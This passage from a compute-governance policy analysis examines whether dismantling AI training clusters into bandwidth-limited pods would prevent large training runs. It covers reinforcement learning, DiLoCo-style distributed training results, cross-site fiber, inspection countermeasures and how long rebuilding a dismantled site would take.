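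Dispersed machines can contribute rollouts over slow connections because, as Kryś and colleagues point out, they only have to send back the text of the attempts and their scores, while other machines compute the gradients. Kryś and colleagues add that reinforcement learning can involve 1,000 forward passes for every backward pass, compared with one for one in pre-training. This ratio overstates the difference in work, because a model makes a separate forward pass for each token it writes, whereas one backward pass can cover many tokens. The share of time that Lou and colleagues report is a better guide.

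There is little published evidence on how well dispersed reinforcement learning works. The main example is INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model that the company Prime Intellect trained this way. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which it seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They don't know whether the dispersed training or a more general flaw in the method caused this. INTELLECT-2 is therefore evidence that such training can run, but not that it produces better models.

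Generating text to train other models on needs even less communication. At 1 Mb/s, a pod could send out about 59,000 tokens per second, and all 780 pods could send about 4 trillion per day. At that rate, the dismantled site could send out as much text as the Llama run used, about 15.6 trillion tokens, in about four days. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that producing such data might one day account for most of the cost of training, and that interconnect limits might then not slow training much. The developer would still have to train a model on the data, and the limits would make that slow for a large model.

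### How much training compute this involves

Developers rarely publish how they divide their computing between pre-training and later phases. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending on reinforcement learning was still small at every developer. A year later, the newsletter Signal to Noise, which quotes him, put the post-training share at 80 percent, though that figure is hard to check.

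Cursor, which makes coding tools, disclosed that it used more computing for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than went into pre-training the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). This is weak evidence about general-purpose models, because Digital Applied is a marketing blog and Composer is a specialized coding model.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5. It believes OpenAI prioritized post-training because the returns were better, but couldn't yet scale it up to the amount of compute used to train GPT-4.5. This suggests that reinforcement learning had become important by 2025, but doesn't show what share of training compute it used.

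Shares measured in FLOP also understate how much chip time reinforcement learning takes. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed in pre-training but 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, the same number of FLOP takes twice as long in reinforcement learning. A developer that divided its FLOP equally between the two would spend two thirds of its chip time on reinforcement learning.

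### The objection that progress would continue

A measure aimed at pre-training might leave much of AI progress unaffected. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. By this account, the improvements in OpenAI's models over 18 months came from post-training alone. A ban on new pre-training runs would not have prevented those improvements if OpenAI could have done the same post-training in separate pods.

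Protecting inference also protects another source of progress. Epoch AI argues that models improved by reinforcement learning often need many more steps to solve newly manageable tasks, so each use takes a lot of compute. A dismantled site would still have all the chips it needs to supply that compute.

#### Sending out new weights

One reply is that rollouts have to come from a reasonably recent version of the model, so the developer has to keep sending new weights to the pods. DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 671 GB at 8-bit precision, so loading one new version would take 62 days at 1 Mb/s, or six days at 10 Mb/s. This part of the reply is convincing for training that changes all the weights.

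This argument is less convincing for LoRA, which changes only a small fraction of the weights. An update covering 0.1 percent of R1's weights would be about 1.3 GB at 16-bit precision and would take three hours to reach a pod at 1 Mb/s, so a run could send 1,000 updates in about four months. Whether LoRA would work well enough for a frontier model is uncertain.

The rules for loading models matter more here than the bandwidth limit. If operators could use a fast link once every 48 hours, as in Scher and Thiergart's example, they could load about 180 new versions per year. Rollouts from slightly outdated models can still be useful, and Lou and colleagues tested settings that let a single rollout span several versions. Inspectors would therefore need to check that each load contained an approved model. The trusted server that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose could be used to compare each file's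 digital fingerprint with a list of approved ones.

The updates could also become a bottleneck. If rollouts take 70 percent of the work and updates 30 percent, one pod computing updates can keep only two or three others busy producing rollouts. To use hundreds of pods, the developer would have to split the updates among many of them and exchange gradients over the slow links. The limit would be much looser if rollouts made up 99 percent of the work, because one updating pod could then keep about 100 others busy.

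#### Keeping the base model fixed

Another reply is that reinforcement learning can improve an old base model only so much. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning yields far less information than pre-training for the same amount of computing. A model learns something from every token it predicts in pre-training, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens to earn a single score.

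Developers do seem to think new base models are worth having. SemiAnalysis says OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pre-training and can make progress there again, and Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6, unlike GPT-5, probably wouldn't use less training compute than its predecessor. But 18 months of improvement on one base model is a long time in this field. This reply is plausible but unproven, because nobody has shown how far a developer could get with a fixed base model over several years.

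#### Adding limits on research

States could also restrict reinforcement learning directly. MIRI's draft treaty limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. A 128-chip pod could reach that limit in 23 days at 40 percent of its peak speed, or in about 6 weeks to 6 months at the speeds Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning.

Inspectors would have to know what each pod is doing to enforce a limit on research. A power cap would be easier to check but would also reduce inference. Research limits are still an untested policy option. Checking models when they are loaded onto a pod looks like the most practical addition, but it can't stop a developer from changing a model already running there.

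### Experiments and fine-tuning inside one pod

Together, the 780 pods can still do as much work as before, provided no single job needs more than one pod. They can therefore still support a great deal of research. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* concludes that developers use most of their R&D compute for work other than final training runs.

Many useful jobs fit into a pod of 128 H100s. The standard estimate for training is six operations per weight per token, so a pod running at 40 percent of peak speed could train a new 8-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens in about 11 days, or fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens in about 13 hours. A developer could run hundreds of such experiments at once and compare the results at the end.

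One pod could match the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in about two years, or in roughly one year with 8-bit arithmetic. Training might take longer because the pod's memory would barely hold the model and everything else training requires. If other countries were still training freely, the finished model would be far behind the frontier, but under a global agreement it might not be.

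Small experiments also lead to better training methods, and Scher and Thiergart warn that such progress could eventually make interconnect limits ineffective. Researchers could no longer confirm their methods in very large runs, and some methods that work on small models fail on large ones. This would probably slow progress by an unknown amount.

A state could limit these experiments by choosing smaller pods. LMSYS served DeepSeek-V4-Pro with groups of at most 32 chips for each stage, so a pod of 64 could hold both groups. A pod that size would take about 42 years to repeat the Llama run and 15 months to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP at which MIRI's draft bans training. The H20s that generated the answers in the LMSYS tests had more memory than H100s, so pods of 64 H100s would hold fewer long conversations. At sites with Nvidia's 72-chip racks, technicians would also have to disable links inside the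 rack to enforce the same limit.

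## Whether one model could be trained across the dispersed sites

A single pod of 128 H100s would need 21 years to repeat the Llama run. A state that wanted a large model sooner would have to train it across many pods, over the slow links left after dismantlement. Research on this problem has moved quickly since 2023, mostly through DiLoCo and methods based on it, and developers have now trained a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections.

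### How DiLoCo works

Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced DiLoCo in 2023 so that the copies of a model in data-parallel training could synchronize much less often than after every step. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Douillard, Rush and colleagues describe how a round of training works:

1. Every group of chips starts with the same weights and its own share of the training text.
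2. Each group trains alone for a fixed number of steps, called H. Published runs have used values from about 24 to 500.
3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The result has one number per weight, which records how far that weight has moved.
4. The groups exchange these differences and average them.
5. A second optimizer, called the outer optimizer, treats the average as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the shared weights. Every group loads the new weights and starts the next round.

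Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 and two groups move it to 0.53 and 0.55. Subtracting each result from the starting value gives −0.03 and −0.05, which average −0.04. Subtracting that average from 0.50 gives 0.54, the mean of the two results. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also has momentum, so if a weight has moved in the same direction for several rounds, the optimizer pushes it a little past the mean in that direction.

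In simplified form, with θ for the shared weights, θₘ for the weights of group m after its H steps, and M for the number of groups:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ − θₘ)

v ← μv + Δ

θ ← θ − ηv

Here v is the accumulated movement, μ sets how much of it carries over from earlier rounds, and η sets the size of the update. In the 2023 work, momentum produced much better models than plain averaging.

The differences take up as much space as a gradient, so each exchange is as large as before, but there are H times fewer of them. However, the groups' models diverge while they train separately, and the average of several different models can be worse than any of them. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one group to eight does about as much harm as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same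 effect, 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to produce an equally good model.

### Sending less data and waiting less for it

DiLoCo alone doesn't make it practical to train a very large model over a slow link. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DiLoCoX*, give the example of three clusters training a model with 100 billion weights. Each exchange would send about 533 GB between clusters, which takes 1.2 hours at 1 Gb/s. If a step takes one second, the 500 training steps between exchanges take about eight minutes, so the chips would be idle around 90 percent of the time.

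Compression reduces the size of each exchange. Quantization stores each number with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 32. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Both lose information, so developers often add error feedback, in which each group keeps a record of what it left out and adds it to the next update.

SparseLoCo, the method behind the largest public run, combines all of these. It divides the weight differences into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. Each block therefore takes 896 bits instead of 131,072 at 32-bit precision, a 146-fold reduction.

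Streaming DiLoCo reduces waiting by dividing the model into fragments and synchronizing them at different times while training continues. Douillard, Rush and colleagues used 24 fragments and exchanged one at every step, so the link carried a steady flow of data instead of a burst every 24 steps. Streaming doesn't reduce the total amount of data, but it lets a slower link carry it. Epoch AI reports that streaming, less frequent exchanges and 4-bit quantization together cut the bandwidth requirement about a hundredfold.

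Even so, one slow or broken group can hold up all the others. Decoupled DiLoCo removes this dependence by using a central program that collects updates from whichever groups are ready. The program gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, eight decoupled groups spent 88 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training that could drop failed chips.

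Asynchronous training can produce a worse model if the program applies each group's update without waiting for others. In one test on mixed hardware, accepting updates from one group at a time lowered the average score on image tasks from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding a short grace period, which let more groups report before each update, raised the score to 37.0.

| Method | Communication saved | Cost to the model |
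|---|---|---|
| Training alone for H steps | H-fold | Like losing a third of the compute with eight groups |
| SparseLoCo's compression | 146-fold, from 32-bit values | No obvious loss at 72 billion weights, but no controlled test at that size |
| Streaming | Lower peak, same total | Little if the delay is short |
| Asynchronous updates | None directly; less waiting | Little with a grace period, serious without one |

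### What developers have trained this way

Four runs from 2025 and 2026 show how far these methods have come. Two have no published total for training compute.

| Run | Weights | Link for each group | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCoX, 2025 | 107 billion | 1 Gb/s | Not published |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion | 500 Mb/s in, 110 Mb/s out | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, April 2026 | 12 billion | 2–5 Gb/s | Not published |
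| Pluralis-8B, July 2026 | 8.6 billion | Hundreds of Mb/s | About 2.6 × 10²² FLOP |

DiLoCoX trained the largest model but is the weakest evidence of a complete training run. Qi and colleagues used 160 Nvidia A800 chips, throttled the links between servers to 1 Gb/s, and stopped after 4,000 steps. The system processed 3,728 tokens per second, and at that speed a trillion tokens would take more than eight years. Their headline 357-fold speedup is relative to ordinary training over the same throttled links, not to training on a fast cluster.

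The experiment is more useful for measuring how much each technique raises the loss (a measure of prediction error). Ordinary training reached a loss of 3.90, and DiLoCoX reached 4.20. Without compression, DiLoCoX would have reached 4.02 but run about a third as fast. Qi and colleagues call the 0.3 gap between DiLoCoX and ordinary training negligible, which is hard to accept.

Google's test is closer to normal practice. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States, using 2 to 5 Gb/s between them. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronization over those distances. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 Gb/s, compared with 198 Gb/s for ordinary training. Models trained both ways had almost the same average benchmark score, 64.1 percent compared with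 64.4 percent.

#### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B is the most relevant training run for a dismantled site, because its developers trained a fairly large model on a large amount of text over ordinary internet connections. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Anyone could join, and a scoring system checked each update before the others used it. Participants trained separately for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then exchanged updates in an average of 70 seconds, so the chips spent about 94.5 percent of the time training.

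That percentage may be too high. With the published compression settings, one update is about 2 GB, which would take more than two minutes to upload at 110 Mb/s, and each participant also had to download everyone else's updates. But the run was practical even if the delay was several times longer than reported.

The finished model is roughly as good as older models of its size trained in ordinary data centers. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on almost twice as much text. It did worse on some other tests. These comparisons aren't controlled, because the models were trained on different data. The SparseLoCo paper, *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), reports an MMLU score of 61.1 percent for the same project's model after about a trillion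 tokens of training, so some of the final score probably came from a last phase of training on higher-quality text.

Covenant-72B used about an eightieth of the compute of the Llama run, which Meta put at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Covenant-72B shows that distributed training works at scales well beyond the laboratory, but it was still a small run by 2024 standards.

#### Splitting the model over the internet

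The Pluralis-8B run used an alternative, pipeline parallelism, in which each participant holds only some of the model's layers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 machines, most with consumer graphics chips, took part over 40 days. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. The network processed 63 percent as many tokens as an H100 cluster with the same nominal computing power would have.

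To make this possible, Avraham and colleagues compressed the activations passing between layers about a hundredfold. Scher and Thiergart allowed for the same reduction when they checked whether their 1 Mb/s limit would block pipelines. That allowance looked generous in 2024, but a working system has now achieved it, although with a model about a fiftieth the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

### Evidence that the models suffer

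*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest negative result. The researchers trained a model of about 550 million weights with and without DiLoCo, using nanochat, a small open-source program that covers every stage of building a chatbot. In the DiLoCo run, eight workers synchronized every 100 steps during pre-training.

Pre-training looked fairly successful. Loss fell smoothly, and the DiLoCo model scored 0.179 on a general benchmark, compared with 0.207 for the ordinary one. But when Acker and colleagues trained both models on conversations, the ordinary model reached 33 percent on MMLU, while the DiLoCo model stayed at 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. Switching to ordinary training after pre-training didn't help. Acker and colleagues suspect that the workers had developed incompatible internal representations, and that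 averaging them caused damage that later training couldn't repair.

The larger runs suggest that this doesn't happen to large models. If it did, distributed pre-training would be much less of a threat, since a developer would end up with a model that predicted text well but couldn't learn to be useful. After Lidin and colleagues fine-tuned Covenant-72B on conversations, it scored 26 percent on a mathematics test where Llama 2's chat version scored 11 percent. Douillard, Rush and colleagues also say that their method doesn't hinder later training. Acker and colleagues themselves expect the effect to shrink in larger models, though they think it would remain noticeable.

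Two other models trained over the internet scored poorly on MMLU. Lidin and colleagues measured 32.7 percent for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model from Prime Intellect, and 24.2 percent for an early version of Consilience, a 40-billion-weight model. Consilience was trained with a different method from DiLoCo, so its score is weak evidence about DiLoCo.

Covenant-72B and Google's models synchronized every 24 to 30 steps. INTELLECT-1 and the nanochat model did so every 100 steps, and Lidin and colleagues say that the longer interval makes models worse. The models differed in size and data, so the interval may not be the cause of any difference in quality. But a strict bandwidth limit would force developers towards long intervals, where the evidence for good results is weakest.

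### A few large sites joined by fiber

Removing power from the example site, or limiting how much power any site may use, could spread the example site's chips across fifteen sites of about 6,700 chips, each with its own fast network. If developers can connect these sites with dedicated fiber, they may not need DiLoCo to train a model across them.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* worked this out for a much larger case. Its design spreads 10 gigawatts of computing over 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected in a ring by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion weights, and the sites exchange full gradients after every batch:

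- Each batch takes about 4.8 seconds to process.
- A signal needs 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network.
- With links of 6 petabits per second (6 million Gb/s), a full exchange takes about 220 milliseconds.
- Even if no training happened during the exchange, it would add less than 5 percent to the length of the run.

Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with $290 million going to fiber and $120 million to switches. That is less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. Companies would still prefer single campuses because they are simpler to run, but distance is not a serious technical obstacle for a developer with enough fiber.

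A run like Llama's would need far less. One pair of fibers with the equipment in Epoch AI's design carries 51.2 terabits per second, enough to send Llama's gradients in about 0.13 seconds. All 100,000 chips at the example site would together need about one second per step, so a single fiber pair between neighboring sites would come close to restoring the original cluster. A fast enough switch costs about $20,000.

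#### Why cutting the fiber isn't enough

Dismantlement has to cover the dedicated links between these sites as well as the networks inside them. Technicians can remove the switches and optical modules at each end of a link without digging up the cables, which may carry other traffic. Inspectors can check the points where fibers enter each building.

In 2025, Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reported that two researchers on AI computing, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, expected governments to be able to keep track of distributed training. They reasoned that only about a dozen companies own enough data centers, and that connecting many small sites would require large, visible fiber projects. Google's 2026 test weakens the second reason. Douillard says existing connections between data centers can provide links of 2 to 5 Gb/s without building a special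 network.

Fifteen groups is also within the range that developers have tested. With Covenant-72B's methods, each of the fifteen sites would have to send about 3 Gb/s and receive about 40 Gb/s to train a model the size of Llama at full speed. The receiving rate is higher because each site downloads every other site's update. Both rates are well below the 400 Gb/s of one common data-center link. If the loss from averaging grew as Epoch AI's figure suggests, the run would take about 17 days instead of 10.

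Removing power but leaving each site's internal network intact would therefore do little to stop large training runs, unless states also restricted the sites' ordinary external connections. Cutting the network inside each site as well would be much more effective, because external bandwidth helps training only if it reaches the pods.

### Many small sites on ordinary connections

Opinions have differed on whether hundreds of separate pods could train one model over the internet. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer in 2025 that the internet was too slow and unreliable for frontier training runs. Epoch AI published a more optimistic analysis of the technology that December.

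Epoch AI's analysis finds that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary data parallelism would take about 5,000 years at 60 Mb/s, a typical household upload speed. But the INTELLECT-1 run trained a model with 10 billion weights using only two basic techniques to reduce communication: exchanging updates every 100 steps and sending them as 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimates that stronger compression would allow a model eight times larger, trained with 64 times as much compute. Covenant-72B has since come fairly close to that size. Epoch AI concludes that training at frontier scale over the internet is probably feasible, with a modest loss of quality.

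According to the paper, it is unlikely that anyone will collect enough chips. The largest training runs over the internet at the time had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models. Their compute had been growing about twentyfold per year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. Even if both trends continued, internet runs would need more than five years to catch up.

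Other networks of dispersed computers suggest how far internet training networks could grow. Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, a little more than half the compute of the Llama run. The Bitcoin network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and the same sum would buy enough AI hardware for 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI thinks internet training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 but doesn't expect them to reach the frontier this decade. Companies that could afford a frontier run would build a data center instead, because it is more efficient.

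#### When a state already has the chips

This forecast is little reassurance about a dismantled site, because Epoch AI was asking whether volunteers and small companies could gather enough hardware. A state that dismantled its clusters would already have that hardware. Its 780 pods would contain identical chips, and professional staff would run them, so the state could avoid many of the problems of working with unreliable strangers.

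The economic argument against distributed training fails too, because companies prefer a single data center when they are free to build one. Under an agreement that forbids large clusters, distributed training may be the only way to train a large model. Cloud companies can see which customers rent large amounts of computing, as Transformer notes, but this would not help other states if the government itself ordered the run, so they would need their own inspectors.

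Training would still be less efficient, but the loss might be bearable. Extending Epoch AI's figure to 780 groups gives a loss of about 3.7-fold. If bandwidth were no obstacle, the example site would need five or six weeks, instead of ten days, to repeat the Llama run. This is a rough guess, because Covenant-72B never combined more than 20 groups at once and averaging hundreds may be much harder. Still, a determined government could accept a loss several times larger.

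Preventing training across sites therefore depends mostly on the limit on each pod. There is no special network between sites to remove, states can't shut down the internet, and almost any ordinary connection is faster than the limit. Dismantlement has to cover the whole boundary of every pod, including storage, management networks and wireless links, wherever the owner puts the pod.

### Countermeasures beyond bandwidth

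Besides using pods at declared sites, a state could try to train on chips that inspectors don't know about. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that training over low-bandwidth links remains possible, but that its cost rises steeply as bandwidth falls. Rahman works at MIRI, and his study tests the registration limits in MIRI's draft agreement.

He rates several countermeasures by how well they would work against states and against everyone else.

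| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration limit based on memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |

Rahman recommends all of these except the bandwidth caps. A registry is especially useful because distributed training wastes computing power, so a secret project would need more chips than a normal cluster, and more chips would have to be missing from the records. Trusted servers could also verify roughly where future chips are by timing their replies to signals, since the delay limits how far away a chip can be. Most chips already in use can't support this.

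A secret project would employ many people, and Rahman suggests encouraging them to report it by copying the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of any resulting penalty. He considers this weak against states, whose employees may have nobody safe to report to.

The United States and Russia set a precedent for short-notice inspections by conducting them at each other's nuclear facilities. Finding one site can yield evidence about the rest. But asynchronous training can continue after losing some of its groups, so Rahman advises inspecting suspected sites at the same time. He also recommends ordinary intelligence work, such as examining large purchases. He doesn't think any single measure would stop a determined state.

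His poor rating for bandwidth caps is about caps on internet connections in general, which would affect every household and still miss some of the hidden sites. A limit on traffic between declared pods affects only AI hardware, and inspectors know where to find it. His objection still applies to undeclared chips, which such a limit can't reach.

Rahman's estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates far beyond any experiment. He fitted its main efficiency factors to models with at most 16 billion weights and at most 16 copies, then applied them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. He says he usually assumed worse performance beyond the tested range, and Covenant-72B did better than some of his assumptions. However, he also assumes that the developer has enough good training text, which could make his estimates too optimistic. He considers the general finding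 robust but the exact figures quite uncertain at the largest scales. A state designing an agreement therefore has reason to take the threat seriously without relying on any particular cost estimate.

### How a limit of 1 Mb/s compares

All four runs had far more bandwidth than 1 Mb/s, the limit Scher and Thiergart derived from the traffic of training and inference. Covenant-72B had 110 times as much outgoing bandwidth, DiLoCoX 1,000 times as much, and Google's test 2,000 to 5,000 times as much.

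Link speeds exaggerate the gap, however, because Covenant-72B's connections were idle for most of each round. Spread evenly over the round, its outgoing updates would have needed only about 12 Mb/s. But a pod of 128 H100s is much faster than the eight B200s each participant had. It would finish the same 30 steps in under two minutes, so it would need about 150 Mb/s to avoid waiting.

If pods were connected at 1 Mb/s, training a model the size of Covenant-72B across several of them would be slower than training it on one. Each of Covenant-72B's 2 GB updates would take more than four hours to leave a pod. The whole run took about 5,500 rounds, so sending the updates would take nearly three years. A single pod could do all of the run's computation in under four months.

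The Llama run is a harder test, because one pod would need 21 years. With SparseLoCo's compression, an update for Llama 3.1 405B would be about 11 GB and take about a day to send at 1 Mb/s. More pods wouldn't help much, because the steps have to happen in sequence and larger batches bring diminishing returns. The table shows how long it would take to send just the outgoing updates for all 800,000 steps, at three levels of data reduction relative to ordinary 16-bit gradients.

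| Reduction in communication | Basis | At 1 Mb/s | At 10 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,200-fold | Covenant-72B's compression, with an exchange every 30 steps | 75 years | 7.5 years |
| 10,000-fold | Scher and Thiergart's allowance | 16.5 years | 20 months |
| 37,000-fold | The same compression, with an exchange every 500 steps | 4.5 years | 5 months |

Only the first row is based on a full training run, and that run trained a much smaller model. At the first row's level, a limit of 1 Mb/s makes distributed training slower than training on a single pod. Scher and Thiergart's allowance, which looked speculative in 2024, is still about five times more favorable to the developer than anything Covenant-72B achieved.

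The last row combines the strongest compression with the longest interval. Nobody has shown that they work together on a large model, and there is some evidence against it. In a test by Qi and colleagues on a model with 1.3 billion weights, a version of DiLoCo that synchronized every 500 steps ended with a loss of 5.37, compared with 4.06 for ordinary training. But that run lasted only 4,000 steps, so the groups synchronized eight times, and a longer run might have gone better.

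A limit of 1 Mb/s therefore still blocks a run like Llama's by a wide margin with the methods developers have demonstrated, and would delay it by years even if those methods improved more than tenfold. A limit of 10 Mb/s, the highest that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose, is much less safe. At that speed a group of pods is already faster than a single pod, and with the savings in the last row, the limit would delay a determined state by less than half a year.

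## How long rebuilding would take

A limit of 1 Mb/s per pod works only while the state accepts it. A government that wanted a large model quickly would be more likely to expel the inspectors and reconnect its pods than to spend years sending updates over slow links. Other states would then have to respond within the breakout time, which is the time needed to rebuild the cluster plus the length of the training run. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes training clusters as "costly and slow to reconstitute", but this is truer of some parts than others, and a dismantled site still has its building and chips.

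### The longest chain of steps

Most rebuilding jobs can go on at the same time, so the total time is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before it. Suppose a state has to replace both the transformers and the switches at the example site. New transformers take 24 months to arrive and one month to install, while new switches take three months to arrive and one to install. The site is ready after 25 months, not 29, because technicians can install the switches while they wait for the transformers.

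Removing more equipment therefore doesn't always add delay; in this example, destroying the switches as well as the transformers adds none. But one missing part can delay a whole site. When Elon Musk announced that xAI's second Memphis cluster had reached one gigawatt, Epoch AI published a satellite image suggesting that it had cooling for only 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

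Epoch AI applies the same reasoning when it estimates when new data centers will start operating. It assumes a site starts 150 days after builders finish the roof, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. If cooling or power won't be ready by then, it uses a later date.

### Colossus and other fast builds

Colossus, xAI's first Memphis cluster, started with 100,000 H100s, the same number of chips as the example site. Musk wrote in September 2024 that the work had taken 122 days "from start to finish", Fortune (2024) reported. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, others had predicted 24 months. The company saved time by moving into a former appliance factory instead of building a new one.

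Installing the computers took only a small part of those 122 days. Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said setting up the 100,000 chips took 19 days, compared with four years for a normal data center project. Nvidia says the 19 days ran from the arrival of the first rack to the start of training, so some of the chips may have been added later. That leaves about 100 days for preparing the building, power and cooling.

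Doubling Colossus to 200,000 chips took longer than the 92 days xAI reports. The company's own timeline puts full scale at 276 days after groundbreaking, or 154 days after the first phase ended. Epoch AI dates those two milestones 168 days apart. The 92 days may leave out some of the preparation.

Other companies have been slower. OpenAI took 13 months to switch on the first 147 megawatts of its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Those 147 megawatts almost exactly match the power of the example site. xAI's second cluster, Colossus 2, reached 200 megawatts in six months, while similar projects by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took around 15 months, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited in Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*.

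Typical projects take longer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that going from project approval to first operation takes 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. A 100-megawatt site then needs roughly another year to reach full capacity. The slowest case they mention is a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai, which the American company Colt began operating six years after it bought the land.

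These companies were already trying to build fast. In the same model, a one-year delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt American site about $540 million over the site's lifetime, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. Offering them more money could therefore speed up rebuilding only a little. A government could save more time by using its legal powers to approve work immediately and take equipment from other projects.

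### Switches, optical modules and cables

If the parts are in storage, restoring the network mostly takes labor. If a technician needs ten minutes to run, connect and test each cable, a team of 100 working ten-hour days would finish the example site's 100,000 cables in about 17 days. Configuring the switches and finding faulty links would take more time, and SemiAnalysis notes that chips start working some time after the data center around them does. One month is a reasonable estimate for a state in a hurry. Epoch AI's 150 days from roof to operation would be a cautious upper limit, because it includes work on the interior and racks that a dismantled site wouldn't need.

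If the parts no longer exist, the wait depends on supply. Reliable delivery times for switches and optical modules are hard to find, but the industry produces a lot of both. Nvidia alone sells networking equipment equal in value to the example site's network about every four days. Some of that equipment is for links inside pods, and other customers are already waiting for deliveries, but a government could order a supplier on its territory to serve the site first.

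The state might not need new equipment. Cloud companies keep spares for repairs, and their ordinary data centers contain fast switches that a dismantling agreement would leave in place. If the state took these spares and switches, it could have enough equipment within weeks. Replacing a destroyed network might therefore take one to six months, depending on whether the state needs new equipment.

#### How much of the network a run needs

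The state also wouldn't have to restore the whole network. With a 400 Gb/s card for each chip, a 128-chip pod can send 6,400 GB/s to the rest of the site. If all 100,000 chips worked on the Llama run, each step would take about one second, and each pod would have to send and receive about 810 GB of gradients during each step. That would require about an eighth of the original capacity, although the usual methods of combining gradients need more.

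Destroying half of the network would do little to delay a training run like Llama's. Inspectors would overestimate the delay if they judged it by the share of equipment removed. A government that counted only the newest switches would also overestimate it, because older switches with a quarter of the speed might be good enough.

### Cooling plant

Chillers and pumps are heavier than switches, and technicians have to connect them to pipes and power before testing them. Reinstalling them would likely take one to three months if they are stored nearby.

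The best evidence for how long it takes to replace destroyed equipment is again Colossus, where xAI got 100,000 H100s running within 122 days. It must have obtained and installed most of the necessary cooling in that time. Colossus 2 had less cooling than it needed for one gigawatt, but Epoch AI's estimate of 350 megawatts would still be more than twice what the example site requires. A state in a hurry could probably replace the example site's cooling in three to six months, or sooner if it rented chillers.

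### Transformers, generators and grid connections

Large transformers are much harder to buy than switches. A survey by the research firm Wood Mackenzie from the second quarter of 2025, cited in POWER's *Transformers in 2026*, found average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power plants to the grid. In May 2026, pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* reported waits of up to four years for high-capacity units. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the longest waits in North America at five years.

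The shortage may get worse. Trapnell (2026) reports in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* that researchers at Johns Hopkins University found supply could fall well behind demand as early as 2027. Utilities also order switchgear early because they expect it to be scarce, according to POWER.

Some buyers shorten the wait by paying extra for factory slots before they have chosen a site, and others by refurbishing old transformers. Yury Dvorkin, the lead researcher on the Johns Hopkins study, says that data center developers can outbid utilities by paying a premium for speed. Some brokers argue that there is no real shortage and that buyers look for suppliers in too few places.

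A government could also take finished transformers from other projects. The example site would need only a few, so the government might find enough within months. But manufacturers make large transformers to order, so engineers might have to adapt units intended for other substations.

#### Generating power on site

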